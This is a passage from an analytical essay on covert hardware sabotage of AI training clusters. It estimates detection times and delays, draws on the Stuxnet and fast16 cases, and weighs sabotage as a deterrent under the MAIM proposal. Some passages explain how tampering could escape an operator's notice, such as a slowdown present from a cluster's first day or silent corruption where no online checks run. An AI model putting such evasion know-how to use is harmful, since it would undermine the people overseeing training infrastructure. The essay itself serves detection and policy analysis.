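For stronger evidence, an operator needs a reference from outside the cluster. The operator could repeat some calculations on another company's chips, ideally on a separate network and with separately maintained software. Chips of different designs normally round differently, so unless the run uses a method like that of *OPEN-1B*, the operator has to allow a small margin when comparing results and would miss errors within that margin.

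Another option is to save known-good results. The operator runs a fixed set of calculations on hardware in known condition, stores the answers offline, and repeats the calculations on each new batch of machines and after each firmware update. This catches a fault introduced later if the saved calculations trigger it, but misses any fault the original machines already had.

Recomputing on ordinary CPUs is slow, but detecting a fault present everywhere takes few checks. Suppose a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second and a CPU server three trillion. The server would take about 45 minutes to repeat one GPU's share of a 20-second training step. In a 54-day run, it could check about 1,750 such shares out of billions.

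That would be useless for finding one bad GPU among 100,000, because the server would probably never pick it. But if every GPU has the fault, it doesn't matter which one the server picks. A fault that corrupts each GPU's work in one step out of 1,000 would have an 83% chance of appearing in at least one of the 1,750 checks, and three servers would raise the chance above 99%. Comparing the chips with each other takes little compute and finds faults in individual chips, so using both methods gives much better coverage than using either alone.

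### What it would take to reach a whole fleet

A saboteur who wanted identical errors throughout a cluster would have to alter something that all its machines share, such as the chip design, the manufacturing process or the firmware. The manufacturer sells the same chip to many customers, so an altered design would also reach companies and governments the saboteur did not want to harm, and any of them might discover the fault. The altered design would also have to pass the manufacturer's tests.

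Firmware updates reach thousands of machines within days, but manufacturers normally sign firmware cryptographically so that their devices reject altered versions. Careful operators also release updates in stages, as Vashishtha's team does, which lets engineers compare updated machines with those still running the old version. That comparison helps only if the change affects something they measure.

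Large clusters are rarely uniform, because operators buy machines at different times and run several versions of firmware and software. Fast16's developers faced the same difficulty and had to support eight to ten versions of LS-DYNA. According to Zero Day, they added the versions out of order, which led Symantec's researchers to suspect that the developers received intelligence whenever the engineers using LS-DYNA switched versions. Symantec's Vikram Thakur called the expertise and human effort behind the malware "massive". The malware only had to falsify a few quantities in two known programs. Tampering with a training run would require similar knowledge of software that its developers change constantly.

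Identical errors also leave evidence in every machine. A saboteur who tampers with one GPU can hope that a technician throws it away. If the whole cluster has the fault, an investigator can examine any chip, or compare any machine's firmware with the manufacturer's original. The operator can also rerun some training steps from an old checkpoint on clean hardware months later and compare the results, if the software recorded the original ones.

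Finding the same fault everywhere doesn't prove sabotage, because an accidental design mistake looks the same at first, as the Pentium's did. The fast16 code was clearer evidence of sabotage because it contained instructions for replacing correct results with false ones.

Evidence can also go unnoticed for years. In October 2017, someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. A SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019, and the company published its analysis in 2026. Even then, only one of the site's antivirus programs flagged the file. Zetter reports that it's unclear whether the engineers who received the false results ever found the malware.

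## How much delay hidden hardware sabotage could cause, and whether it could deter

Hidden sabotage is worth a state's effort only if it delays the rival long enough to matter. Operators' figures for failure rates, recovery times and silent errors allow a rough estimate of that delay and of how soon an operator would notice something was wrong.

### When extra crashes would stand out

A cluster like the one that trained Llama 3 has about eight unexpected interruptions a day, or 240 in a 30-day month. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count normally varies by about 15, the square root of 240. A saboteur who raises the rate by 20% adds 48 interruptions, about three times the normal variation. Chance alone would produce that many interruptions in fewer than one month in 500.

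A smaller rise takes longer to see. Let r be the normal number of failures per day and x the rise as a share of it. After n days there are xrn extra failures, and the normal variation is √(rn). The extra failures reach three times the normal variation when

n = 9 / (r x²)

At eight failures a day, an operator would need 28 days to detect a 20% rise and 112 days to detect a 10% rise, which is longer than many training runs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per GPU as Llama 3's would have about 48 interruptions a day, so its operator would detect a 20% rise in less than five days.

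A rise in failures is easier to see when they are sorted by cause. In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs caused about 82 interruptions a month, a count that would normally vary by about nine. If all 48 extra crashes came from GPUs, the rise would be more than five times that variation. Sorting helps only if engineers assign the causes correctly, which is difficult because a fault in one part often shows up in another.

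Real failure rates are much less steady than the calculation assumes, because failures come in groups. In Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, for example, seven bad servers caused 37 interruptions, about five each. If all failures came in groups of five, 240 interruptions would amount to 48 independent events, and the monthly count would normally vary by 5 × √48, or about 35. A rise of 48 would then happen by chance in about one month out of 12.

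The underlying rate also changes over time. Kokolis and colleagues found that it varied sevenfold within 11 months in Meta's research clusters. Interruptions on Meta's Prometheus cluster fell about ninetyfold in its first year, and nobody could have detected a 20% rise during that decline. A longer record doesn't solve this, because the older data come from a cluster with different firmware, software and wear.

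### How much time extra crashes would waste

The checkpoint formula gives the other half of the comparison when applied to the two hypothetical systems from the earlier discussion of recovery. The slow system needs one minute to save a checkpoint and 10 minutes to restart, while the fast one needs 5 seconds to save and one minute to restart. Both normally crash eight times a day, and the run would normally take 90 days on either.

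| Rise in crashes | Time until the rise stands out, if the normal rate is steady | Delay on the slow system | Delay on the fast system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 days | 2.3 days | 9 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 days | 5.9 days | 22 hours |
| 100% | 1 day | 12 days | 1.7 days |
| 200% | 7 hours | 26 days | 3.2 days |

The delays assume that the extra crashes continue for the whole run and nobody removes their cause. A saboteur can waste more time only by causing more crashes, and every crash leaves a record, so more harmful sabotage is also easier to notice. Doubling the increase in crashes roughly doubles the delay but cuts the time until the increase stands out to a quarter.

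After noticing a rise, the operator still has to find and remove the cause. If that takes two more weeks, a 20% rise would delay the run on the slow system by about a day, and a doubling would delay it by just under two days. On the fast system, the delays would be about four and seven hours. Subtle and obvious sabotage would cause roughly the same small delay. The delays in the table would occur only if the operator never found the cause.

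The saboteur also loses tampered machines as the operator removes them. Doubling the crash rate for 90 days takes 720 extra crashes. If the operator removes each GPU after its first crash, which is close to Meta's policy of quick isolation, the saboteur needs 720 tampered GPUs, or 4.4% of a cluster the size of Llama 3's. If each GPU causes five crashes before removal, the saboteur needs 144. Each removed GPU goes through a repair shop, where a technician might open it. Tampering with firmware or shared equipment would cause more crashes per act of sabotage, but those crashes would share one cause that investigators could find.

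Larger runs are more exposed because they have less time between failures. If the fast system normally crashed every half hour, as 100,000 GPUs would at the Llama 3 failure rate, doubling the crash rate would delay a 90-day run by about a week. Elastic training, which lets the healthy replicas continue, would reduce the delay.

How long a delay must be to matter depends on how far apart the rivals are. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field), Delaney uses the same figure as the smallest delay that counts. To add six months to the 90-day run, a saboteur would have to make crashes nearly eight times as frequent on the slow system and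 about 75 times as frequent on the fast one. The formula is only rough at such rates, but no operator would mistake that many crashes for bad luck on a cluster that had been running well.

A new cluster such as Prometheus is a partial exception, because engineers expect failures at first and their diagnoses are least reliable then. A saboteur could try to prolong this early period. There are no published figures for how much delay this would add, since nobody knows how quickly a given cluster would have become stable without interference.

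### Slow machines and silent errors

Slowing a run delays it more efficiently than crashing it, at least when the operator recovers quickly. A 1% slowdown adds 22 hours to a 90-day run, more than twice as much as 20% more crashes would add on the fast system. A 5% slowdown adds four and a half days.

A single slow server is enough to cause this, but it is relatively easy to find because it arrives late at gradient exchanges. Slowing all the machines equally would avoid that, but the operator could still see the change if it happened during a run. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and individual steps vary by about a second. The average over 1,000 steps, or five and a half hours, would be accurate to within about 0.03 seconds, so a 1% slowdown, which adds 0.2 seconds, would show clearly. But changes to the training software also alter the speed, and an engineer would probably suspect those first.

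If a slowdown exists from a cluster's first day, the operator has no earlier speed to compare it with. The operator would have to notice that the machines are slower than the manufacturer's figures or the same hardware elsewhere, and real training jobs rarely reach the advertised speed. A 5% loss might therefore last for the cluster's whole life. It would make every run a little longer or more expensive, but the operator would already have used the measured speed to plan the next run.

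The same silent error can be obvious or invisible depending on whether the operator checks the arithmetic while the model trains, so how visible an error is doesn't show how much harm it does. Going by ByteDance's experience, an operator using online checks such as AEGIS would find between 62 and 160 accidental incidents in a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs. With a range that wide, 20 tampered chips could easily pass as accidental faults. But the operator would also remove the chips that the checks caught, usually before they did much damage, so the unrecognised sabotage would achieve very little.

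Without online checks, the operator would see only errors that visibly disrupt training, as three of ByteDance's 18 did. The rest could continue unnoticed for weeks. If the damage was discovered only in the finished model, the operator would lose up to 90 days. Running the training again on the same machines before anyone had found the cause would bring the total loss to as much as six months.

That makes undetected corruption the only one of the three kinds of sabotage that could plausibly cause a strategically important delay while staying hidden, but it also has the weakest evidence behind it. Nobody has shown publicly that a few tampered chips can spoil a very large model without causing a visible spike. For the corruption to stay hidden, the operator would also have to skip replay on other machines, miss the loss of quality in tests of saved copies, and never check the results on hardware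 from outside the cluster.

### Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges

Stuxnet is a well-documented case of sabotage hidden among ordinary breakdowns. The malware, which researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges are fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or weapons. Those at Natanz broke often even without interference, so the plant's designers had made them quick to replace, much as data-centre operators keep spare servers.

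*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) draws on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 220 centrifuges in three months. If most of the 1,000 failed within one quarter, that was four to five times that rate.

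Most of the trouble was in one of the plant's modules, which held 18 groups of 164 centrifuges. In June 2009, 12 of the groups were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by the following February Iran had disconnected 11 groups, or 1,804 machines. The older, neighbouring module ran relatively well.

The rise was too large to be chance, and the Iranians knew that something was wrong, but they didn't know what. The malware had switched off the warnings that alerted operators to changes in the centrifuges' speed. Hiding the cause was enough to disrupt the enrichment work. According to Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, scientists and officials blamed each other, shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired staff. One participant in the operation said that the failures "should make them feel they were stupid".

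Stuxnet also stayed hidden for a long time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version, apparently active by late 2007, that secretly closed valves in six of a module's 18 centrifuge groups. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. Outsiders identified Stuxnet only in 2010, when security experts in Belarus found it after a coding error had let it spread beyond Iran.

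Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran. In 2010, Albright and colleagues thought it had failed if the aim was to destroy all the centrifuges, but might have succeeded for a while if the aim was a limited setback that was hard to detect. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose in the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve. A later report by the same institute, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and slowed its expansion. Part of that delay came from Iran shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months while it looked for the cause.

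Others rate the effect lower. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, wrote in 2013 that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's summary of Barzashka's case, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran had more centrifuges afterwards than before.

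The Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes a similar point with Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, which grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Growth alone doesn't show that Stuxnet failed, because the programme might have grown faster without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the size of the delay will probably stay in dispute. None of these accounts suggests that Stuxnet stopped the programme.

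At Natanz, operators saw an abnormal failure rate for months and still looked for the cause in the wrong place. The same could happen in a training run, so the estimates of delay above, which allow two weeks to find the cause, may be too low. In other ways, an AI cluster is a harder target. Natanz's operators relied on instruments that the malware controlled, while engineers can compare a GPU's timing and results with those of thousands of others. A failed GPU also delays the job by minutes, while a broken centrifuge could send out a shock wave that destroyed others in its group.

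A saboteur would also find it harder to measure success against training runs than at Natanz, where anyone could count the centrifuges using the IAEA's quarterly reports. AI companies rarely publish their failure rates, so a saboteur would need spies to learn whether a cluster had slowed down, whether its operator was suspicious, or whether the tampered parts had ever been used.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

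Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring reckless AI projects through the prospect of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that no country will start a nuclear war it can't survive. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covertly degrading training runs to striking data centres.

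*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades the rival that it will be worse off even if the attempt succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can make an attempt fail. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy, so an attack would set them back without ending the project. By MIRI's figure, even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

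MIRI's analysis also draws on war games in which teams play the American and Chinese governments. The teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The critique's author had yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even open strikes, stopped AI development, but admits that the sample is small. This fits the estimates above for crashes and slowdowns. A state that believed permanent dominance was at stake would be unlikely to give up over a delay of days or weeks.

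A two-week delay would matter more in a period when AI systems do AI research without people than in an ordinary year. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about this period because a developer might gain an overwhelming lead soon after it began. But they expect it to last months or years, which would also give the victim time to recover.

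Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on almost every count. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and the counterattack is almost certain to work. Progress in AI has no such clear threshold, a victim may not know who sabotaged it, and the sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because the project is dangerous, so MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur. They add that the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent, and that even a rival that pressed ahead would have to spend heavily on protection.

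The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr objects to the whole approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a standing threat to attack on ambiguous evidence would put both on a hair trigger. His argument about targets applies less to covert tampering than to missiles, since tampering needs no aircraft and little warning, but his argument about ambiguous evidence applies to it even more strongly.

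Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of a slowdown of at least six months. The estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance that hidden hardware sabotage alone would have this effect must be much lower.

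### A hidden fault sends no message

Covert degradation of training runs is the lowest step on MAIM's escalation ladder, which rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the early steps can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage that passes for routine failure can't serve as that signal. An operator who replaces a GPU and blames a bad solder joint has lost a little time but received no warning, so the rival state has no reason to change its plans.

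Vićić and colleagues explain the difficulty with an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling. Coercion works only if the victim knows that a particular action brings harm and that the harm will end if the action ends. A developer that doesn't know it is under attack can't connect its crashes with anything it did.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence doesn't always require an identified culprit, since a developer who expected sabotage might hold back without knowing who would carry it out. But that expectation would have to come from a public threat or from sabotage that someone had discovered, so sabotage that stays hidden doesn't add to deterrence.

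Repeated sabotage might deter a rival even if the attacker never admits to it. Vićić and colleagues cite a 2025 model in which the victim of anonymous attacks gradually notices that the attacks follow certain actions of its own. In a training cluster, that pattern would be very hard to recognise, because the actions an attacker would most want to punish, such as starting a much larger run or bringing a new cluster into service, normally bring more failures anyway.

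Hidden sabotage could still discourage a state by making it doubt its own abilities, a mechanism that Vićić and colleagues model. As a made-up example, suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its programme is sound. A sound programme has a bad quarter 20% of the time, and a flawed one 80% of the time. After a bad quarter, a government that never considers sabotage should lower its confidence from 50% to 20%.

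If the government also thinks there is a 50% chance that a saboteur is at work who would spoil the quarter whether the programme is sound or flawed, a sound programme would have a bad quarter 60% of the time and a flawed one 90% of the time. After a bad quarter, the government's confidence that the programme is sound would then fall only from 50% to 40%. If it were certain of sabotage, it would learn nothing from the bad quarter and its confidence would stay at 50%.

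In the full model, hidden attacks can help make a state abandon a project if doing so would also relieve it of a burden such as sanctions. The effect fades as the victim comes to expect attacks. The attacker may then have to continue with no benefit, because if the attacks stopped, the victim would keep blaming its real failures on sabotage and grow more confident.

AI developers would be harder to discourage than Iran's engineers. Meta has published how often its runs fail, and several companies have trained very large models, so a laboratory with twice as many crashes would have little reason to conclude that the task was beyond it. It might wrongly conclude, for example, that a new chip or model design doesn't work, and abandon it. That could do more harm than the crashes, but a saboteur could neither predict such a decision nor use it to make a demand.

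### Telling the rival in private

A state could try to combine secrecy with deterrence by hiding the sabotage from the public but admitting it to the other government. The admission would convey the message that deterrence requires, and without a public outcry, the victim might feel less pressure to retaliate.

A rival that admits to sabotage has to offer proof to be believed, such as the location of a tampered machine. Once the operator has examined that machine, it can remove the others like it and close the route by which they arrived, so the rival loses that access. Any further threat depends on other access that the rival can't demonstrate without losing it too, and the operator couldn't tell such a threat from a bluff.

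A state with several independent ways into a cluster could reveal one and still have others, which would make its threat credible, at least for a while. But the threatened delay would be only days or weeks by the estimates above, unless the remaining tampering corrupted results without being caught. The other government would also start the checks that make corruption hard to hide. In the model by Vićić and colleagues, confidence in the attacker's ability weakens hidden attacks.

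A government that claims sabotage without proving it gives up less than one that offers proof. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or simply say that it had, and so keep the United States from trusting its own models in sensitive uses. A claim of hardware sabotage could have the same effect. The operator could test the claim by repeating a sample of recorded training steps on machines from another source. This would expose a fault that affects many steps, but it could not rule out a single altered step among 230,000. The remaining doubt would matter most to a military that needed near certainty, and much less to a company selling a chatbot that passes its tests. A government that repeatedly made such claims without evidence would also lose credibility.

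Admitting sabotage also gives up the protection that made hidden methods attractive. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattacks appeal most to states when deterrence is intact and an open attack would be too dangerous. A private admission still carries some of that danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Extra GPU failures would fall far short of that level, but a government that learned they were sabotage could retaliate in kind, and the first state would then have to work out why its own clusters were failing.

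### Suspecting sabotage in ordinary faults

If sabotage became a publicly known threat, operators would begin to suspect it where there was none. Suppose that sabotage raises crashes by 20% in one month out of 100, and that an operator investigates whenever crashes are at least 20% above normal. The operator would investigate about half of the sabotaged months. If failures come in groups of five, it would also investigate about one in 12 of the months without sabotage, which makes about 16 false alarms for each real one.

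Each alarm leads to an investigation much harder than an ordinary repair, because to rule out sabotage an engineer has to find out what caused the fault, not just get the server working again.

Suspicion can also fall on people. Vićić and colleagues describe how leaders who stop blaming failures on incompetence may start to suspect disloyalty, and how this can damage an organisation. An AI company that suspected its technicians or a supplier might delay its own run more than the tampered chips would have. A state could therefore cause some delay through rumour alone, though it could not control whom the company blamed.

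Mistaking accidents for sabotage can also damage relations between states. Lindsay notes that people blamed hackers for blackouts in Brazil in 2007 and 2009, although no evidence of hacking emerged and each blackout had a simpler explanation. He also mentions the story that the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 with doctored software, for which another researcher found little corroboration. A government that had been told to expect sabotage might have mistaken the failures in the early months of a cluster like Prometheus for an attack and retaliated, when the cause was loose connections. Mazarr fears this kind of misperception, which can occur without any sabotage.

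The effect of hidden sabotage therefore depends heavily on how well operators can recover without knowing the cause. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues recommend resilience over threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand attack, so that it can get through the transition to human-level AI however it unfolds.

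MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. That advice has probably come too late for hidden hardware sabotage, because companies already install faster checkpoints, spare machines and online checks to save money on accidental faults. In the example above, moving from the slow system to the fast one cuts the delay caused by twice as many crashes from 12 days to less than two, whether the crashes are accidental or deliberate.
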